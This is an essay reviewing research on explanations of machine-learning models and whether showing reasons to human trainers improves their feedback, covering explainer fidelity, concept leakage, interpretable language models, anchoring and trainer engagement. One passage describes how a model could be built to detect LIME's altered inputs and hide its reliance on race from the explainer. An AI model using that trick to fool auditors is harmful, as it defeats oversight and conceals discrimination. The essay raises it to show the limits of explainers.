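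Rudin gives a case where the choice between correlated features had serious consequences. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in the linear model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. The formula is secret, so outsiders can't simply look. (This says nothing about whether the scores are fair, since a score can harm one group more than another without using race.)

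Even a faithful reason can mislead people about the world. "Asthma lowers risk" was a faithful reason for the original pneumonia model's predictions. Weld and Bansal suggest adding a feature to the data for whether the patient had recently seen a lung specialist. A model trained with that feature would probably learn that asthma by itself raises the risk.

Now suppose a second network uses asthma and ignores wheezing. The two networks agree on every record, but the same reason would be true of only one of them. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that equally accurate models can give contradictory reasons for the same input. In the pneumonia project, the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, and researchers inferred that the network had too. This finding weakens that inference. Each round of corrections also produces a slightly different model, whose reasons may differ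 from the previous one's, so a builder has to measure fidelity again after each round.

A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave language models 400 patient messages and descriptions of patients, of which 144 involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of these, or about 105 on a more lenient reading of its answers. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity could tell hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.98.

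The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity down into thousands of features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and forced the top 20 to the levels typical of correctly flagged cases. This changed none of the verdicts on the hazards. If displayed, those features would have looked like very good reasons, even though they had no measurable effect on the answer. The autoencoder was trained on little text, so a better one might have found features that affected the verdicts.

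### Concept scores that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck computes its answer from named concept scores, but this doesn't guarantee fidelity, because a score can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a network gives articles about men's sport a "sports" score of 0.9 and articles about women's sport a score of 0.8. A person would read both scores as "this is about sports". But if the next step multiplies the score by 20, the difference of 0.1 shifts the output by 2 on the log-odds scale, so the answer depends partly on the athletes' gender.

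Researchers call this concept leakage. The displayed reason passes the experiment described earlier, because changing the "sports" score changes the output by exactly as much as its weight implies, but the score's name is inaccurate. Madsen and colleagues therefore distinguish causal faithfulness, which concerns the number, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns the description people read. A trainer needs both. Someone who raises a "sports" score from 0.8 to 0.9, for example, would think the correction was trivial.

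Leakage arises because training rewards accurate answers, and extra information in the scores makes answers more accurate. One defense is to feed the correct concept labels into the later part of the network during training, so that it can't learn to use extra information in the scores. Madsen and colleagues did this all the time at first and then about half the time. They had stopped by the end of a later training stage, because a model in use has no correct labels. The pressure towards leakage could therefore return in the last part of training.

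### Hidden and unsuspected signals

Someone could also build a model to deceive an explainer. LIME tests a model only on altered copies of a case, and random alterations produce odd cases, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. A lender that wanted to hide its use of race could add a detector for odd cases, so that the model used race for real applicants and income for the odd ones. LIME would report income as the reason, and its surrogate could match the model on nearly every altered copy. This is a failure of validity, since the model doesn't handle the copies the way it handles real applicants. This method wouldn't work on the rules in a gate, but a lender could hide its use of race just as well in a leaky concept score.

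Accidental faults are a different problem, because nobody knows what to look for. Rudin describes a network, studied by Zech and colleagues, that was meant to detect disease in chest X-rays. It had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on some images and indicated the type of machine used. Rudin, a critic of explainers, concedes that even an explanation of an opaque model would have exposed this fault.

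That is plausible for a printed word, which a heat map can highlight because it sits in one place. It is less plausible for a signal with no single location, such as a slight difference in brightness between two hospitals' machines. The heat map would probably highlight the lungs, and a doctor would approve. The maps for the *Pong* players looked just as sensible, and people test a player by hiding a paddle only if they already suspect that the player relies on it.

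A plausible picture is also weak evidence that a model is sound. Adebayo replaced the last layer of an image classifier with random numbers, which destroys its ability to name objects, and then applied 15 explanation methods to it. The methods still produced pictures that looked reasonable to people. The earlier layers were intact, so the methods may have been picking up the outlines of objects, and outlines would tell a trainer little about why the model chose a label. The demonstration uses one example, and the company sells an alternative, but anyone can repeat the test.

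Similar doubts apply to sparse autoencoders, a newer tool. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which randomized versions did as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. If randomized versions can do as well, a good score on those tests doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use transparent ones instead. If the argument is right, most hybrid systems are a mistake in medicine and criminal justice. It runs roughly as follows:

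1. If an explanation matched the opaque model completely, it could replace the model.
2. So if people still need the opaque model, the explanation must be wrong somewhere.
3. People can't tell in which cases it is wrong, so they can't rely on it in any particular case.
4. For most high-stakes decisions, a transparent model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
5. People should therefore use the transparent model by itself.

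The argument is that if the transparent model is good enough, the opaque one is unnecessary, and if the transparent model isn't good enough, its reasons will mislead. Rudin adds that anyone who keeps both has to troubleshoot two models.

Step 2 is too strong. It holds for an explanation that tries to reproduce the whole model, but a statement about one case can be exactly true without doing that. For example, a researcher can test the statement "For this patient, removing asthma from the record would raise the log-odds by 0.6" by running the network. Such a statement leaves out a great deal, but that does not make it false. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) make the more careful claim that a surrogate is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Testing can reduce uncertainty about its faithfulness.

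Step 3 is the strongest part of the argument. Rudin points out that nobody could trust explanations that agree with the model 90% of the time, because a tenth of them would be wrong. Displaying both models' answers would reveal where they differ, but not where they agree for different reasons, which is where a trainer's corrections are most likely to be wasted.

Whether step 4 holds depends on the task. Rudin has good evidence for it when the data are records with meaningful features. Three rules about age, sex and past offenses predict reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on New York City's electrical grid, Rudin's team found that the algorithms they compared differed by at most 1%, and that understanding the results and repairing the data brought larger gains.

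Rudin also gives a general reason to expect this. A limited set of data usually allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, called the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. The argument is sensible but gives no guarantee, and Rudin presents it as a theory that still needs testing. Even if a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard.

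### Replies to the argument

Transparent models may do worse on text and images. Wang and Lin say that such models can sometimes match opaque ones but more often lose on complicated tasks. Rudin counters with neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the opaque ones they were derived from. A network's last step can therefore be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but a person still can't read how the network determines which parts are similar.

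In *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (2024), Kenny and Shah measured the cost for text more directly. They took a language model that classifies documents and made it base its answers on concepts that people had defined. On insurance claims the concepts included "the insured driver is liable", and accuracy fell from 68.7% to 60.8%. On beer reviews it fell from 84.2% to 77.4%. When the model could learn its own concepts, the best versions scored 69.0% and 83.7%, almost the same as the original. (The paper's text gives 85.05% for the second figure, but its results table lists that score under human-defined concepts.)

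The version that scored 85.05% used the human-defined concepts, but its summary of each sentence could draw on the rest of the review. This removed the loss of accuracy but made the concepts less reliable. The strongest concept matched the human label only 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the less accurate version. This looks much like leakage, although Kenny and Shah don't test for it. It suggests that part of the loss of accuracy comes from making the concepts match their names.

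Another reply is that surrogates, though unreliable, can still help people find a model's faults, which is much less demanding than certifying that there are none. Suppose a researcher uses a surrogate to identify ten possible faults in an opaque model, and only four are real. The researcher can test each one by changing the input and running the model again, and so find the four real faults with ten quick tests. But if the surrogate reveals no possible faults, the model may still have many, as in the example where 8 of 10 errors came with sensible reasons. Afroogh and colleagues, who are otherwise harsh critics of explainers, treat debugging as a legitimate secondary use.

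I find this the best defense of a hybrid system, but it comes with a condition.

Someone has to run the tests before the corrections are used in training. In this example, a trainer who struck out every suspicious reason without testing them would correct the model six times for things it never did.

### Language models built to be interpretable

Some researchers try to escape the dilemma by building the readable part into a large model from the start. Steerling-8B, which has about 8 billion weights, is the largest publicly available language model of this kind, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026). It has a concept layer just before its output. The score for each possible next piece of text is an exact sum:

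score = labeled concepts + unlabeled concepts + remainder

The model has about 33,700 labeled concepts, which an automated system drew from millions of documents, and about 100,000 unlabeled concepts, which the model learned by itself. At most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts contribute at a time. The remainder is whatever the concepts don't capture.

Adebayo calls the model "fully transparent by design", but Madsen and colleagues say they do not regard the entire model as understandable to people. As in any concept bottleneck model, the network that produces the concept scores stays opaque.

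They report that concepts account for 87.6% of the output on average. That figure includes the unlabeled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can read. It also counts the size of each contribution regardless of its sign. Suppose the labeled concepts contribute +3, the unlabeled ones −3 and the remainder +1. The concepts would account for 6 of 7 units, or 86%, even though they cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the remainder.

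How much the concept layer lowers performance is in dispute. Steerling-8B averages 51.6 on seven standard tests, and six open models of similar size average between 48.2 and 67.3. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But those models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the concept layer's effect.

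A fairer test is to train the same kind of model with and without the layer. Madsen and colleagues did this at smaller sizes and concluded that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models get larger. The trend is hard to interpret because the concept layer made up about 89% of the smallest models, which put them at a disadvantage. They also tried removing the remainder so that the whole prediction would go through the concepts, but performance dropped enough that they kept the remainder. As with the insurance claims, the model lost little performance when it could keep some information outside the named concepts, and more when it couldn't.

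If the named concepts are the model's reasons, changing them should change its output in the expected way. This often happens in open-ended writing. Madsen and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen concepts, and another language model rated how clearly the resulting text expressed them on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.25, compared with 0.03 for an earlier version of the model with no concepts strengthened. Adebayo reports that suppressing concepts cut harmful outputs from 80% to 29%.

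The results were much worse on the medical cases. Basu and colleagues adjusted the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. Their best setting corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, which is not significantly different. The best setting turned the hazard concepts off, which is hard to reconcile with those concepts being the model's reasons for raising an alarm.

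Basu and colleagues suggest that the concept layer contributes very little to the output, because 99.92% of the concept scores were close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the design allows only 32 of the 33,700 concepts to be active, and about 27 were. Basu and colleagues also appear to have generated these answers with some randomness, so some verdicts might have flipped without any adjustment. Still, a trainer who read the hazard concepts as the model's reasons and corrected them would have done no better than someone who picked concepts at random.

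## Whether reasons make feedback better

A faithful reason improves training only if it changes what the trainer tells the model. Premise 2 holds that trainers who see reasons give better feedback than trainers who don't. Feedback can be better in at least three ways:

- Accuracy: more of the labels are right.
- Information: a response carries more than a label does, such as which word misled the model.
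- Independence: different trainers make different mistakes, so the mistakes tend to cancel out when a developer combines their answers.

Reasons can improve one aspect of feedback quality and harm another. Accuracy applies only to tasks with a right answer. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (2026) distinguishes correcting a system's objective errors from moving the system closer to its user's way of thinking, as people do when they train a program to sort their email. Experimenters usually choose tasks with a right answer so that they can score the feedback.

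### Labels given with the model's answer in view

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) tested the premise directly in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*. They had 36 online workers teach a model to predict, from facts such as age, occupation and working hours, whether a person earns more than $80,000 a year. Each worker labeled 20 cases for an early model, trained on only two labeled cases, and 20 for a late model, trained on 200 more. Workers were given the cases the model was least certain about, and the model was retrained after each label.

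The workers were in three groups of 12. The first group saw only the facts about each person and gave a label. The second also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was right. The third saw the prediction and a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it.

The model was a logistic regression, so the reasons came straight from its weights. Ghai and colleagues avoided opaque models partly because explanations of them are not perfectly faithful. That makes the experiment a clean test of premise 2, but not a test of a hybrid system. The preprint gives these averages:

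| | Facts only | With prediction | With prediction and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the early model | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Agreement with the late model | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct labels, early | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Correct labels, late | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Early model's accuracy afterwards | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Late model's accuracy afterwards | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |

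Workers who saw the model's prediction and its reasons agreed with the model significantly more often than workers who saw only the facts. This is anchoring, in which seeing a prediction shifts a person's own judgment toward it. The reasons may have added little to this effect, because agreement did not differ significantly between workers who saw only the prediction and those who also saw reasons.

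Neither the labels nor the resulting models differed significantly in accuracy between the groups. With 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

The model selected the cases it was least certain of, which may also explain why anchoring did no visible harm. Its predictions on those cases were probably not much better than guesses. If a worker gives in to the model on ten cases and the model is right on five, the worker gains five correct labels and loses five. If the model had selected typical cases, it would have been right more often, and giving in would have raised the workers' accuracy. But they would also have approved more of the errors they were there to correct.

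Seeing reasons helped workers judge how good the model was overall, but didn't measurably help them label individual cases. Workers who saw reasons rated their trust in the early model at 2.42 out of 5 and in the late model at 2.99, which fits the real difference in quality. In the other two groups, trust was slightly lower for the late model than for the early one.

Anchoring is harder to assess when nobody knows the right labels, because it is hard to tell whether people learned from an explanation or were merely persuaded by it. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), people refined a language model's instructions for labeling tweets without correct answers to check against. The model's explanations sometimes drew people's labels towards its own. Participants still wanted the explanations, and one said they had given "some insights to modify my rules".

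### Ratings and comments on the reasons

Ghai and colleagues also asked the workers who were shown reasons to rate those reasons. For both the early and the late model, ratings were higher when the model's prediction was right, so the ratings contain information that could help in training.

But a worker who rejects a prediction will usually rate its reasons poorly too, so the rating may add no information beyond the label. To check, the researchers analyzed accepted and rejected predictions separately. Workers tended to rate the reasons higher when they rejected a correct prediction than when they rejected a wrong one, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). If the difference is real, a training program could give less weight to rejections whose reasons were rated highly.

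Among accepted predictions, the ratings did not separate correct ones from incorrect ones. This is the more serious problem because a wrongly accepted prediction enters the training data as a confirmed label, and the rating was the only extra signal that might have revealed the error.

Workers who saw the model's reasons wrote richer comments than those who saw only its prediction. The prediction-only group wrote almost entirely about the features they themselves considered important, while nine of the 12 who saw reasons responded to what the model had done. One was "not sure why females would be rated negatively", and another wanted marital status to count somewhat less. A third said that years of education stop mattering beyond a certain age, which a sum of separately weighted features can't express.

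The experiment trained the model only on the labels, so it used none of these comments. Some wouldn't have helped anyway. Two workers were confused when the model predicted a low income even though nearly every bar pointed towards a high one. The model's starting point was low because most people earn less than $80,000, and the other bars didn't outweigh it, so any correction from those workers would have targeted a fault that didn't exist.

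### Correcting words instead of messages

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) built EluciDebug, the email sorter mentioned earlier, to test what happens when the system can use such corrections. In explanatory debugging, a system shows the reasons for its prediction and the user corrects those reasons.

In a study of EluciDebug, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a program that sorted messages about hockey and baseball. The program began with ten labeled messages and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Thirty-seven of the people could only label messages. The other 40 also had EluciDebug's display of reasons, where they could add, remove and reweight words.

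The program was a naive Bayes classifier, a transparent model that compares how often each word occurs in the two folders. It estimates the probability of a word in hockey messages as

P(word | hockey) = (p + F) / (sum of p + F over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the labeled hockey messages. The other number, p, is a count of pretend occurrences. It is normally 1, so that a word the program hasn't yet seen in a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. When a user drags a word's bar up, the program raises p.

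Suppose, using invented numbers, that "goalie" occurs four times in the hockey folder, its p is 1, and the counts and p values of all words sum to 100. Its probability is then 5/100, or 5%. If a user raises p to 11, the probability becomes 15/110, or 13.6%. If the word's probability in the baseball folder is 1%, each "goalie" in a message now multiplies the odds of hockey by about 14 instead of 5. To get a similar effect by labeling, the user would have to find and label hockey messages containing ten more occurrences of the word.

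Corrections of this kind improved the classifier more per action. Kulesza and colleagues counted each label and each change to a word as one action, and measured the classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Each action by the group with reasons raised F1 by 0.34% on average, compared with 0.16% for the group that could only label. After 30 minutes, the two groups' classifiers scored 0.85 and 0.77, respectively.

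However, the lead depended on limiting people who only labeled messages to ten words. EluciDebug started with only the ten most informative words to keep the display short, and only people with the editing tools could add more. They added about 35 on average. The researchers later retrained each person's classifier on all the words in the messages they had labeled, ignoring the word edits. The labels-only group then scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87, because its members had labeled nearly four times as many messages.

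In the retrained classifiers, each label from people who had seen reasons raised F1 by 0.97%, compared with 0.65% for each label from people who had not. Part of that gap must come from diminishing returns, since early labels improve a classifier more than later ones. But after equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group was never ahead. Almost anyone can tell hockey from baseball, so if reasons did improve the labels, they probably did so by helping people choose more useful messages to label.

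The group with reasons also scored 52% higher on a test of understanding, with 15.8 points out of 24 compared with 10.4. The test asked where a classifier would file each of 12 short messages, and why. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic, where the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. But only the group with reasons had a list of the classifier's important words during the test, so some of the gap may be due to looking up answers. Neither group understood that the number of messages in each folder also influenced the predictions, although EluciDebug's display explained this.

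One group received both the reasons and the tools for correcting them, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Kulesza and colleagues paired the two because they expected people to become frustrated if they could see a fault but not fix it. Ghai and colleagues gave people reasons without tools and found no gain in learning. The tasks were different and the groups were small, but both results fit the idea that a reason helps training mainly by giving the trainer something to correct.

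### Editing the rules behind a neural network

Most of this research uses transparent models. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveyed 15 studies that used feedback on explanations to repair models that process text. Nine of the 15 used naive Bayes or logistic regression, and only two used the large pretrained language models that dominated the field by then. Four simulated the human feedback. Good results from editing a word list in naive Bayes show little about whether feedback would improve a network that has no such list.

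*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a hybrid system. The study used small neural networks to predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from four or five features, and explained each network with a surrogate decision tree. The trees matched about 97% of the networks' predictions. Of the 43 participants, 15 could only read the tree. Another 14 wrote their own rules, which the software converted into a network. The last 14 also wrote rules and could ask the system, CoExplain, to suggest improvements.

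The researchers deliberately created a disagreement by training the original networks on one part of the data and giving participants a guideline rule from another. They then tested the final networks on both parts.

| | Read the tree | Wrote rules | Wrote rules with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the network's original kind of data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Accuracy on the guideline's kind of data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |

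The edits moved the networks towards the guideline and away from their original data. The gains on the guideline's data look large, but the overall difference between the groups on that data was not significant. The gains also provide little evidence about the quality of people's feedback, because participants who could only read the tree could not give any.

Participants who wrote rules were much better at predicting their network's answers. With the tree in view, they correctly predicted about 90% of its answers on house prices without suggestions and 88% with them, compared with 62% for people who only read the tree. But they were largely predicting their own rules, and one said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

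Chen and colleagues also estimated how many labeled cases it takes to match an edited rule. In a simulation on the heart disease data, an ordinary network needed 148 to do as well as the average CoExplain participant's network. Labeling them at 6.6 seconds each would take about 16 minutes, while participants spent an average of 3.4 minutes editing. The comparison favors editing because the simulated labels came from the guideline rule, which participants had in front of them when they started. It shows that copying out a known rule is faster than labeling enough examples for a network to learn it, but editing would save no time for a doctor who can recognize a sick patient but can't explain how.

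People may also correct a model towards reasons that sound right but work badly. In a preliminary study, Chen and colleagues asked 14 people to write rules with a more accurate guideline available. Most preferred rules that matched their own thinking. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". That preference would have helped in the pneumonia project, where the doctors understood something that was hidden in the records, but it does harm when the data are sound and the trainer's beliefs are wrong.

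### Corrections that spoil a good reason

Trainers can also make a correct reason worse. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 713 people believed they were correcting an image classifier. Each person saw heavily blurred photographs of faces, each with a box marking the area that had supposedly led the classifier to detect a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place.

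The experiments can't show whether giving reasons is better than giving none, because every participant saw boxes and there was no classifier to learn from the corrections. But the researchers knew where each face was, so they could score every answer by how much of the correct area it covered.

In the first experiment, 24 of the 40 boxes were exactly right, eight covered a quarter of the correct area, and eight missed it. Someone who confirmed them all would have scored 0.65. Participants averaged about 0.76, so their feedback improved the reasons overall. They raised the score of the faulty boxes from about 0.13 to 0.69, but lowered the score of the correct boxes from 1 to 0.80 by moving some that were already in the right place.

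On the photographs where the face was hard to find, the losses outweighed the gains. Participants scored 0.62, slightly below the 0.65 they would have earned by confirming everything. In the second experiment, they scored 0.66, compared with about 0.68 for confirming everything. Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as generally satisfactory, which is fair for the easy photographs, where it scored 0.88 and 0.89. The blur and the time limit probably made people worse than they would be at normal work. Still, a system that asks trainers to correct reasons should offer a "not sure" option, which these participants did not have.

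### Whether first impressions last

A trainer sees a model's reasons one after another. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020) describes how the predictions and explanations build up a "narrative" about the model over many rounds. If the beginning of that narrative affects how the trainer interprets the rest, the quality of feedback will depend on which cases happen to come first (an order effect).

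Pesenti and colleagues had reason to expect an order effect. In earlier work by Nourani and colleagues (2021), people who first saw a system succeed came to rely on it too much, and people who first saw it fail underestimated it. However, those participants could not correct the system, and they chose which cases to inspect.

To test for order effects within a session, Pesenti and colleagues showed everyone the same boxes but varied when the errors appeared. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The average quality of the corrections was almost identical, at 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. The only clear order effect was on faulty boxes in hard photographs. The corrections of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the faulty box by 0.19, compared with 0.24 in the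 other two groups, so early errors made people rely slightly less on the model.

In the second experiment, participants worked through 40 photographs, saw a five-second message that the model was updating, and then corrected 40 more. The quality of the boxes in the first session did not affect how much people agreed with the model in the second. The researchers suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. That would help in training loops, where the model changes all the time.

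*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports something similar about annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system. Seeing three errors at the start had no strong or lasting effect on them. Their attitudes toward AI seemed to matter more. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they missed fewer of its errors, although more than half of the annotators never answered the attitude survey. Requiring annotators to supply corrections raised their accuracy only from 66% to 68%.

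### Five trainers and one hint

Developers often have several people label the same case and take the majority answer. This works well when people make different mistakes. Suppose five trainers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are, and for an individual accuracy of p this has a probability of

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

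At p = 0.7, this comes to 83.7%. The vote is far more accurate than any one trainer.

Now suppose that all five trainers see the same hint, such as a model's prediction with its reasons, and that the hint points to the right answer in 70% of cases. It raises each trainer's accuracy to 85% in those cases and lowers it to 35% in the rest.

| | Hint right (70% of cases) | Hint wrong (30% of cases) | All cases |
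|---|---|---|---|
| One trainer without the hint | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| One trainer with the hint | 85% | 35% | 70% |
| Majority of five without the hint | 83.7% | 83.7% | 83.7% |
| Majority of five with the hint | 97.3% | 23.5% | 75.2% |

The hint leaves each trainer's accuracy unchanged but lowers the vote's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. It makes the trainers wrong on the same cases, and there the majority outvotes whoever got it right. Hiring more trainers barely helps. With 25 trainers, the independent vote would be right about 98% of the time and the vote with the hint about 72%. For five trainers to vote as accurately with the hint as without it, the hint would have to mislead them less, so that each was right about 51% of the time in the cases where it is wrong. Their average accuracy would then be about 75%, so the hint would have to make each trainer noticeably more accurate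 just to keep the vote as good as it was.

The anchoring in this example is stronger than what Ghai and colleagues observed. Trainers' agreement with the hint rises from 58% to 79%, while in their experiment agreement with the model was 8 to 12 percentage points higher among workers who saw reasons than among those who saw only the facts. A hint with half the effect would be closer to their result. Each trainer's accuracy would be 77.5% where the hint is right and 52.5% where it is wrong, and agreement would rise by 10.5 points. The majority would be right 80.9% of the time, a loss of about 3 points.

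An experiment that checks only individual accuracy would miss this loss. Ghai and colleagues couldn't have measured it, because each of their workers taught a separate model and nobody combined the labels. The higher agreement they found is a warning sign, but it doesn't show how often several people would have made the same error by following the model.

Errors that trainers share do damage even when their labels aren't put to a vote. A network trained on many labels can partly average out scattered mistakes, but it will learn a mistake that most of its trainers repeat. If they repeat it because the model suggested it, the new labels strengthen the fault the trainers were supposed to remove.

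Ghai and colleagues propose two remedies but tested neither. A system could show a few important features without revealing the model's prediction, or it could ask trainers for their own answer before showing them anything. Asking first looks safer, because even a list of features can hint at the prediction. The developer would get independent labels to combine, and the trainers could still correct the model's reasons afterwards.

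## Whether reasons make trainers give more feedback

Asking trainers for their own answer first protects the independence of their labels, but it takes time, and so does reading reasons. Premise 3 holds that trainers who see reasons still give enough feedback to matter in training. The amount they give depends on how long they keep going, how many items they judge per hour, and how many corrections they make per item:

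corrections = hours × items per hour × corrections per item

Seeing a system's reasons may slow trainers down but give them more to correct in each item, and it may make the work more interesting or more tedious. In the EluciDebug study, people who could only label got through nearly four times as many messages as people who also read and edited reasons. Everyone had 30 minutes, so the study doesn't show how long either group would have continued by choice. Most research on how long trainers choose to continue has used programs that learn to play games.

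### Rewarding a program as it acts

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, is a method for training a program (an agent) with rewards and punishments from a person who watches it act. In *Tetris*, where the player fits falling pieces into complete rows, it works as follows:

1. For each possible placement a of the next piece on the current board s, the agent predicts the reward that the trainer would give. This prediction is written Ĥ(s, a).
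2. It makes the placement with the highest prediction.
3. The trainer presses one key for a reward (+1) or another for a punishment (−1). Repeated presses make the signal stronger.
4. The agent adjusts its weights to bring Ĥ(s, a) closer to the reward it received.

If the agent predicts 0.6 for a placement and the trainer punishes it, the agent lowers that prediction and its predictions for similar placements. If the trainer does nothing, the agent learns nothing from that move. The agent never uses the game's score, and it considers only the reward for its next move. Looking only one move ahead can work because a person who judges a placement has already considered its later consequences.

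Each response from a trainer takes a fraction of a second and gives no reason, so the agent needs many of them. But Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues point out in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that trainers tend to give plenty of feedback early and very little later.

### More feedback and worse play

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) tested whether trainers would do more if the agent displayed information about itself. They analyzed data from 51 people who trained *Tetris* agents online as often as they liked for a week. Sixteen saw only the game. Another 16 also saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game, and 19 saw a chart of its uncertainty about each move. Neither chart included reasons for the agent's moves, so the experiment shows how people respond to information from the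 agent in general.

The first five rows of the table are scaled so that the average for the plain game is 1. The rates per hour and per piece come from dividing the group averages.

| | Plain game | Performance chart | Uncertainty chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | 1 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Pieces placed during training | 1 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Key presses | 1 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| Key presses per hour | 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
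| Key presses per piece | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 927 | 1,242 | 645 |

People who saw the performance chart gave more feedback only because they trained for longer. They pressed the keys less often per hour than people who saw the plain game. The uncertainty chart increased both training time and the rate of feedback, but the agents trained with it played worst. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the ranking of the three groups is only suggestive, but nearly five times as much feedback produced no measurable improvement.

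The uncertainty formula suggests why:

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

The three d's are the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards that have already received feedback. If they are 10, 20 and 40, U is 17.5. When the trainer presses a key, the current board counts as one that has received feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U falls to 6. It falls by the same amount whether the trainer rewards or punishes the move, so a trainer who wants to shorten the bar can press either key.

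Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, simulated trainers who sometimes pressed keys at random. They took the records from the plain game and gave each move without feedback a 25% chance of receiving a random reward or punishment. The resulting agents closely matched the uncertainty group's agents in final play and average uncertainty. After the first 400 moves, a 50% chance matched the uncertainty better, which suggests that trainers became more distracted once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows that random key presses would explain the result, though it can't prove that people made them. Li and colleagues conclude that asking for more feedback helps only when trainers have a real judgment to give.

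They also describe an earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues, in which the agent deliberately made moves it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers gave feedback more often, but the agent again ended up playing worse.

Competition worked better. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2014), 85 people trained agents through Facebook. Trainers who saw a leaderboard trained longer, gave more feedback and produced better agents. Notifying them of their rank raised the average training time further but did not improve the agents. A leaderboard gives no reasons, so a builder who only wants trainers to keep going has a simpler option than explanations.

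Li and colleagues sum up the *Tetris* results with the management saying "you get what you measure", and the same problem could arise with reasons. If a system marked each unreviewed reason in red until the trainer responded to it, trainers would probably respond more, but some would clear the marks without thinking about the reasons. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a more sparing design. By default, its agent tells the teacher only about an uncertainty that would be especially informative to resolve. It also states its current beliefs, but only when the teacher's behavior suggests a misunderstanding, because constant displays could overload the teacher.

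### Reasons from the trainer to the machine

Trainers can also give reasons instead of receiving them. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) extends TAMER so that a trainer who punishes a move can add a counterfactual explanation, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, a trainer might punish a left turn and add "turning right would have been better here" or "turning left would have been right if the goal were over there". Unlike a hybrid system, the agent doesn't explain anything to the trainer.

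One such response gives the agent two examples, a bad move and a good one. Training also pushes the network's internal representations of the two examples apart. On three simple control and navigation tasks, agents generally learned faster with these explanations than with rewards and punishments alone, especially early on. Naming a better move helped more than describing a different situation. An extra example that was correct but unrelated to the punished move helped less, so the benefit didn't come only from more data.

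Programs that had already learned the task played the trainers, so they could name a better move instantly and without effort. The experiment therefore shows that such a response can teach an agent more, but not that people would give it often or correctly. Karalus and Lindner acknowledge that they didn't measure the extra mental work. The survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) cites the experiment when it lists quick human feedback as a strength of explanations that a machine gives to people. The experiment isn't evidence for that, because it involved neither people nor explanations from the machine.

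The result is relevant to premise 3 in another way. The premise requires enough feedback, and if the system learns more from each response, it needs fewer of them.

### When agreeing is easier than correcting

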